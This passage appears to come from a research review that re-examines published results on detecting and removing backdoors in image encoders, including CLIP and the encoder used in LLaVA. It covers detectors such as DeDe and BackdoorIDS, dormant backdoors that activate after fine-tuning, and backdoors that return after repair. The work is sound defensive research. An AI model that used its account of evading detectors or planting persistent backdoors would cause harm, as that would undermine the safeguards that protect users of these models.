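- Precision at one or more realistic proportions of triggered pictures. Experimenters can calculate this from a balanced test if the detector doesn't learn from the test data. If it does, as ASSET does, they need to run it again at each proportion.
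- The rule for the cutoff and the data used to set it. Those data shouldn't include the test pictures unless the defender would have them too.
- The share of clean pictures accepted, and clean accuracy both with rejections counted as errors and with them left out.
- The attack success rate before and after detection, using the same cutoff as the detection results.
- Every adjustment made for a particular attack, next to the result with default settings. Baselines should get a similar amount of tuning and be judged on the task they were designed for.
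- The average and spread over several training runs and several backdoored encoders, instead of the best run. Small tests need a margin of error as well: BackdoorIDS caught 97 of BadVision's 100 triggered pictures, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 91% to 99%.
- A test against an attacker who knows the detector, with the detection result and the attack success rate side by side.

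The last test needs both the detection result and the attack success rate because an attacker may be able to evade a detector only by weakening the backdoor. This happened in Feng and colleagues' test of DECREE, where evading the detector lowered the attack success rate so much that the attack looked like a failure by that measure. The detection result alone would have made DECREE look easy to defeat.

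## Do published results hold when other groups test the same detectors?

Three papers from 2026 tested DeDe, the detector that rebuilds images from their embeddings, and it generally did worse than in the original paper by Hou and colleagues. Two of the three also tested several older detectors. The three papers share no authors with the original or with one another, but each presented its own defence or attack.

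### DeDe in the BackdoorIDS tests

In March 2026, Huang and colleagues compared DeDe with their own detector, BackdoorIDS. They trained DeDe's decoder on STL10, so their DeDe results should be compared with those Hou and colleagues got with STL10.

| Attack | Original test: encoder | Triggered caught | Clean flagged | Outside test: encoder and pictures | Triggered caught | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
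| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 97.2% | 2.83% | ResNet-18, house numbers | 89.01% | 18.50% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-18 | 92.1% | 7.9% | ResNet-34, traffic signs | 69.94% | 20.94% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 27.9% | CLIP, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.20% | 25.26% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 27.9% | CLIP, ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 55.12% | 27.97% |
| BadVision | Not tested | – | – | CLIP, ViT-L, in LLaVA-1.5, captioned photographs | 7.00% | 29.68% |

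The share of triggered pictures also differed, at 50% in the original test and 5% in the outside one, but this probably matters little. When Hou and colleagues lowered the share to 1%, DeDe still caught 95.5% of DRUPE's triggered pictures and flagged 8.3% of the clean ones.

A different cutoff can't explain the gap on DRUPE either. Changing the cutoff moves the detection rate and the false alarm rate in the same direction, but in the outside test DeDe caught fewer triggered pictures and flagged more clean ones. The scores of triggered and clean pictures must have overlapped more than in the original test.

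The test pictures are a more likely cause. Hou and colleagues probably used CIFAR10, since they mention 10,000 pictures, the size of its test set. CIFAR10's classes are nearly the same as STL10's, but a decoder trained on STL10 has seen few house numbers or traffic signs, so it may rebuild them badly whether or not they carry a trigger.

The DRUPE backdoor was also weaker in the outside test. Without a defence, it worked on 83.05% of triggered traffic signs, compared with at least 97% in the original paper, so some of the pictures that DeDe missed were probably harmless. The attack succeeded on about 525 of the 632 triggered pictures without a defence and about 125 with DeDe, so DeDe stopped 76% of the attacks that would have succeeded, which is better than 70% but still well short of 92%.

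The two papers' tests match most closely for BadEncoder on house numbers, because both used a ResNet-18. Their results without a defense were also nearly the same, with clean accuracy of 78% to 80% and attack success above 99%. With DeDe, the attack success rate fell to 1.53% in the original paper and to 10.90% in the outside test. Hou and colleagues don't report how many clean house-number images DeDe rejected, so a stricter cutoff could explain their lower rate. They also appear to have used the decoder trained on CIFAR10 for this result, not the one trained on STL10.

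The outside result for BadCLIP with a ResNet-50 is the least reliable row in the table, although it looks like a successful replication. The outside paper reports that DeDe missed 29.80% of triggered pictures, but also that 36.68% of attacks succeeded with DeDe in use. A flagged picture counts as a failed attack, so the attack success rate can't exceed the miss rate. If 36.68% is correct, DeDe caught at most 63% of triggered pictures. The two papers may also have tested different backdoors, because they cite the same source for BadCLIP but the original paper describes its trigger as invisible and the outside paper describes it as a patch.

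### Why BadVision looked cleaner than clean pictures

DeDe did worse on BadVision than a detector that ignored the trigger, which would flag triggered and clean pictures equally often. DeDe flagged about 30% of the clean pictures but only 7 of the 100 triggered ones, so a flagged picture was less likely to contain a trigger than an unflagged one. Even with so few triggered pictures, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

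Huang and colleagues blame the complexity of the photographs, which could well explain the false alarms. But it doesn't explain why adding a trigger to such photographs made them less likely to raise an alarm, since the triggered photographs are just as complex.

One possible explanation is that the decoder outputs a blur when it can't decode an embedding well. A blur tends to have a lower squared error than a detailed image whose edges are slightly out of place. If the decoder produced blurs for triggered pictures and misplaced detail for clean ones, the triggered pictures could have the smaller errors. Comparing the reconstructions would test this.

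The encoder was also very different from those in the original paper. It takes images 336 pixels wide, while Hou and colleagues describe settings for images up to 224 pixels wide. STL10's images would need enlarging three and a half times. The result is good evidence that DeDe's published settings don't carry over to this system, but weaker evidence that no version of DeDe could work on it.

### DeDe on encoders trained on ImageNet

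Chen and colleagues tested DeDe again in June 2026, on the same ImageNet pictures and backdoored encoders they used to test their Platonic Defense. All nine encoders were ViT-B/16s. Seven were versions of DINO, which learned from pictures alone, and two were versions of CLIP.

They report AUCs, whereas Huang and colleagues report only true and false positive rates. To compare them, we can estimate an AUC from each pair of rates by assuming that the scores of clean and triggered pictures follow bell curves of equal width. If T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then:

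$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(T) - \Phi^{-1}(F)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For DRUPE in the March test, T is 69.94% and F is 20.94%, which Φ⁻¹ converts to 0.52 and −0.81. The difference is 1.33, and dividing by √2 gives 0.94. About 83% of the curve lies below 0.94, so the estimated AUC is 0.83. The formula gives 0.98 for DRUPE and 0.95 for CTRL when applied to DeDe's own rates with STL10. The reported values are 0.976 and 0.911, so the estimates can be off by a few hundredths.

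| Attack | Hou and colleagues, matching data | Hou and colleagues, STL10 | Huang and colleagues, STL10 (estimated) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 | – | 0.93 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Early CLIP backdoor | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.69 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.80 and 0.69 | 0.68 |

Only DeDe's result on the CTRL attack clearly held up when Chen and colleagues tested it. That agreement suggests their version of DeDe worked, so a faulty version probably doesn't explain the lower scores on the other attacks. In at least one experiment they also used the decoder with the best AUC, which would have favoured DeDe.

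The most surprising result is for the early CLIP backdoor, where DeDe went from perfect separation to an AUC of 0.69, even though both papers used a ViT-B/16 and trained the decoder on ImageNet pictures. The experimenters made the backdoored encoder differently. Hou and colleagues took their implementation from the paper on DECREE, while Chen and colleagues continued CLIP's training on captioned pictures, some with a trigger and a false caption. If the grid of missing pixels in DeDe's original reconstructions was peculiar to one encoder, a perfect score on that encoder is weak evidence that DeDe works on other CLIP encoders with the same kind of backdoor.

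Trigger size may explain part of the drop on BadEncoder. In one experiment on a DINO encoder with this backdoor, the patch was 50 pixels wide on a picture that is normally 224 pixels wide. It covered about 5% of the area, half as much as BadEncoder's usual patch covers on small pictures. DeDe had similar trouble with small triggers when DEFUSE's developers tested it.

### The best detector depends on the encoder

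The same experiments compared DeDe with Beatrix, which looks for unusual combinations of features, and with the neighbour-based method for finding poisoned images in CLIP's training data. They also included Decomp, a defence from a 2025 paper on backdoors in CLIP. The table gives the average AUC on each kind of encoder.

| Detector | DINO, seven attacks | CLIP, two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeDe | 0.78 | 0.69 |
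| Beatrix | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Neighbour-based method | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Decomp | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Platonic Representation Defense | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The neighbour-based method ranked last on DINO and first on CLIP, so a paper that tested only one of these encoders would have missed the difference. Both were ViT-B/16s, so the network design can't explain it. The encoders differed in their training, the attacks used on them and how the experimenters inserted the backdoors.

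Results varied a lot between attacks, which the averages don't show. The neighbour-based method had an AUC of 0.49 on CTRL, about the same as guessing, 0.05 on BadEncoder and 0.00 on Noisy-Alignment. An AUC near zero means the detector separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them the wrong way round. The method flags isolated pictures, and BadEncoder packs its triggered embeddings tightly together, so if the test contained many triggered pictures, each would have had very close neighbours. The method's developers had seen a milder version of this problem at a poison rate of 10%. A test with a more realistic proportion of triggered pictures might therefore have given a much better result on DINO.

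The perfect score on CLIP agrees with the developers' own tests, in which the method detected patches very well. It is useful independent evidence that the method works on the type of model it was made for.

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix before DRUPE existed. Chen and colleagues later tested it on DINO and report an AUC of 1.00 against both DRUPE and BadEncoder. On CLIP, however, Beatrix scored 0.76 on the early backdoor and 0.41 on BadCLIP. Ma and colleagues' perfect detection rate on CLIP was against BadEncoder's easier backdoor.

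These scores are hard to read as replications because some of the backdoors were much stronger than those of the same name in earlier papers. SSL-Backdoor worked on 99.96% of triggered pictures here, compared with less than 10% when Feng and colleagues tested it. CTRL also reached 99.96%, on a dataset with 1,000 classes, compared with 20.4% in its developers' own tests on one with 100. Chen and colleagues trained the DINO encoders directly to give triggered pictures the wrong embeddings, whereas the original versions of these two attacks only poisoned the training data. We can't infer from high scores on the strong versions how well a detector would find the weak ones. In Pan and colleagues' tests, for example, Beatrix missed nearly all the images from two weak patch attacks.

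The comparison is more believable because it doesn't always favour the new method. On DINO, Beatrix and Decomp had a higher average AUC than the Platonic Representation Defense, and on CLIP the neighbour-based method did. Someone who knew which kind of encoder they had could have beaten the new detector on either by choosing an older one, provided they could meet its requirements. At most, the table shows that the Platonic Representation Defense was the only detector to average above 0.9 on both kinds of encoder, and its CLIP average is based on two backdoored encoders.

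### Seven defences against dormant backdoors

In November 2026, Jin and colleagues tested seven defences on their dormant backdoor, which activates only when a user fine-tunes the encoder. Most of the tests used ResNet-50s fine-tuned on the 45 classes of satellite photographs. After this fine-tuning, the trigger worked 87.05% of the time.

Two of the defences were the scanners Neural Cleanse and DECREE.

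| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Released models flagged | Fine-tuned models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Neural Cleanse's one success was probably luck, because the real target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. A defender who acted on that ranking would have investigated the wrong classes.

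The backdoor's dormancy may not be why these scanners failed, because they also missed nearly all the fine-tuned models, in which the backdoor was fully active. The trigger is another possible cause, since DECREE had already missed faint, spread triggers like this one in ordinary, active backdoors. The experiment did not include a dormant backdoor with a patch trigger, which would have helped separate the two causes. The reported results also don't include an ordinary patch backdoor that DECREE is known to catch, which would have shown whether this reimplementation of DECREE was working.

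DeDe lowered the attack success rate by rejecting most pictures, including clean ones. The rate fell from 87.05% to 17.68% on the fine-tuned ResNet-50s and from 53.42% to 6.97% on fine-tuned CLIP models, but DeDe rejected 79% of clean pictures on the ResNet-50s and 89% on CLIP.

The paper's other figures can be used to estimate how many triggered pictures DeDe accepted. On the ResNet-50s, the attack succeeded on 95.56% of the triggered pictures that DeDe accepted. If accepted pictures account for the whole 17.68%, DeDe must have accepted about 18.5% of the triggered pictures (17.68/95.56), compared with 21.2% of the clean ones. For CLIP, the same calculation gives 10.6% of triggered pictures, compared with 11.1% of clean ones. DeDe therefore accepted triggered and clean pictures at similar rates, which fits the report that its AUC was close to guessing.

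A badly chosen cutoff could explain the mass rejection. Satellite photographs may be harder to rebuild than the decoder's training pictures, which would put most of them above a cutoff based on the training error. But the cutoff can't explain an AUC near 0.5. DeDe scored above 0.9 in its original tests with matching data, even on invisible triggers. Fine-tuning may also have hurt detection by leaving less detail in the embeddings, although nobody has tested this on these models.

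CLIP-Inspector did much better, flagging all five backdoored CLIP models after Jin and colleagues adapted it to their setting. Its repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.07%. With 45 classes, about 2% of pictures belong to the target class anyway, so the repair seems to have removed the backdoor completely. Researchers who introduce an attack have little reason to exaggerate a defence's success, so this is among the more convincing results in the study.

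It is less clear whether CLIP-Inspector can find a backdoor while it is still dormant. Jin and colleagues seem to have run it after fine-tuning, when the backdoor was active and the classifier's list of 45 classes was available. The accuracy after the repair matches the fine-tuned models' 95.10%, whereas the released models scored 2.27% on the same photographs. They also report no results for clean CLIP models, so we can't tell from this experiment how often the adapted version raises a false alarm.

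### Repaired backdoors that came back

In the same study, Jin and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor with Fine-Pruning, which deletes inactive neurons, and with MIMIC, which trains one encoder to imitate another. After each repair, they trained the model further on clean pictures and measured the attack again. The table includes a released model with no repair for comparison.

| Repair | Attack success straight after repair | After further clean training |
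|---|---|---|
| None, released model | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| Pruning, released model | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, released model | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference, released model | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Pruning, fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, fine-tuned model | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference, fine-tuned model | 2.89% | 25.06% |

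For the released models, the middle column is almost no help in judging the repairs, because the attack success rate was already 0.01% beforehand. The last column shows that the backdoor partly returned every time, but that the repairs did some lasting good. A user who applied MIMIC with a clean reference before fine-tuning ended up with a success rate of about 20% instead of 87%. The results also varied a lot between models. For MIMIC with a pruned reference on released models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 73%.

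Neither repair quite matches its original version. Liu and colleagues defined Fine-Pruning to end with fine-tuning on clean data. Jin and colleagues report that last step as further training, which raised the attack's success rate from 20.13% back to 47.63%. It is fairer to say that the complete method cut the success rate from 87% to 48%. Liu and colleagues also stopped removing neurons when clean accuracy began to suffer, whereas Jin and colleagues removed a fixed 20% of the channels in each chosen layer. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 62% before the extra training restored it.

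Jin and colleagues' change to MIMIC is more important. In Han and colleagues' original procedure, a new network starts with random weights, but Jin and colleagues describe using a reference encoder to clean the suspect one. A new network that had learned only from a clean reference would have no backdoor to bring back, so the repaired model must have kept some of the suspect encoder's weights. The return of the backdoor is therefore evidence against repairing a suspect encoder in place, but it doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive the original procedure.

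The remaining defence, MARTINI, reconstructs triggers and retrains the model to give the correct labels. It lowered clean accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% and left the attack success rate above 99%. After further training, the attack still worked 81.50% of the time. The paper says that this test started from a fine-tuned model, but the starting figures, 92.21% accuracy and 99.51% attack success, match those it gives elsewhere for the encoder before the attacker hid the backdoor, a version no user would receive. If the figures are right, MARTINI was tested on a stronger backdoor than the other defences were.

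### How far a few encoders can go

All three groups stood to gain if existing defences did poorly. Poor results for DeDe make BackdoorIDS and the Platonic Representation Defense look more useful, and a long list of failed defences makes a new attack look more serious. The groups also had to write or adapt much of the code themselves, and they had less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Hou and colleagues were in the same position when they compared ASSET and DECREE with DeDe.

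The small number of encoders is at least as serious a problem. At 95% confidence, if DECREE catches none of five backdoored models, its true detection rate on that attack could still be as high as 45%, and if CLIP-Inspector catches all five, its true rate could be as low as 55%. These limits apply only to models made in the same way, with the same attack and data.

The input-level tests also appear to have used only one encoder for each combination of attack and architecture, regardless of how many pictures they included. DeDe's AUC was 1.0 on one encoder with the early CLIP backdoor and 0.69 on another of the same design, so results can vary much more between encoders than papers usually report between detectors.
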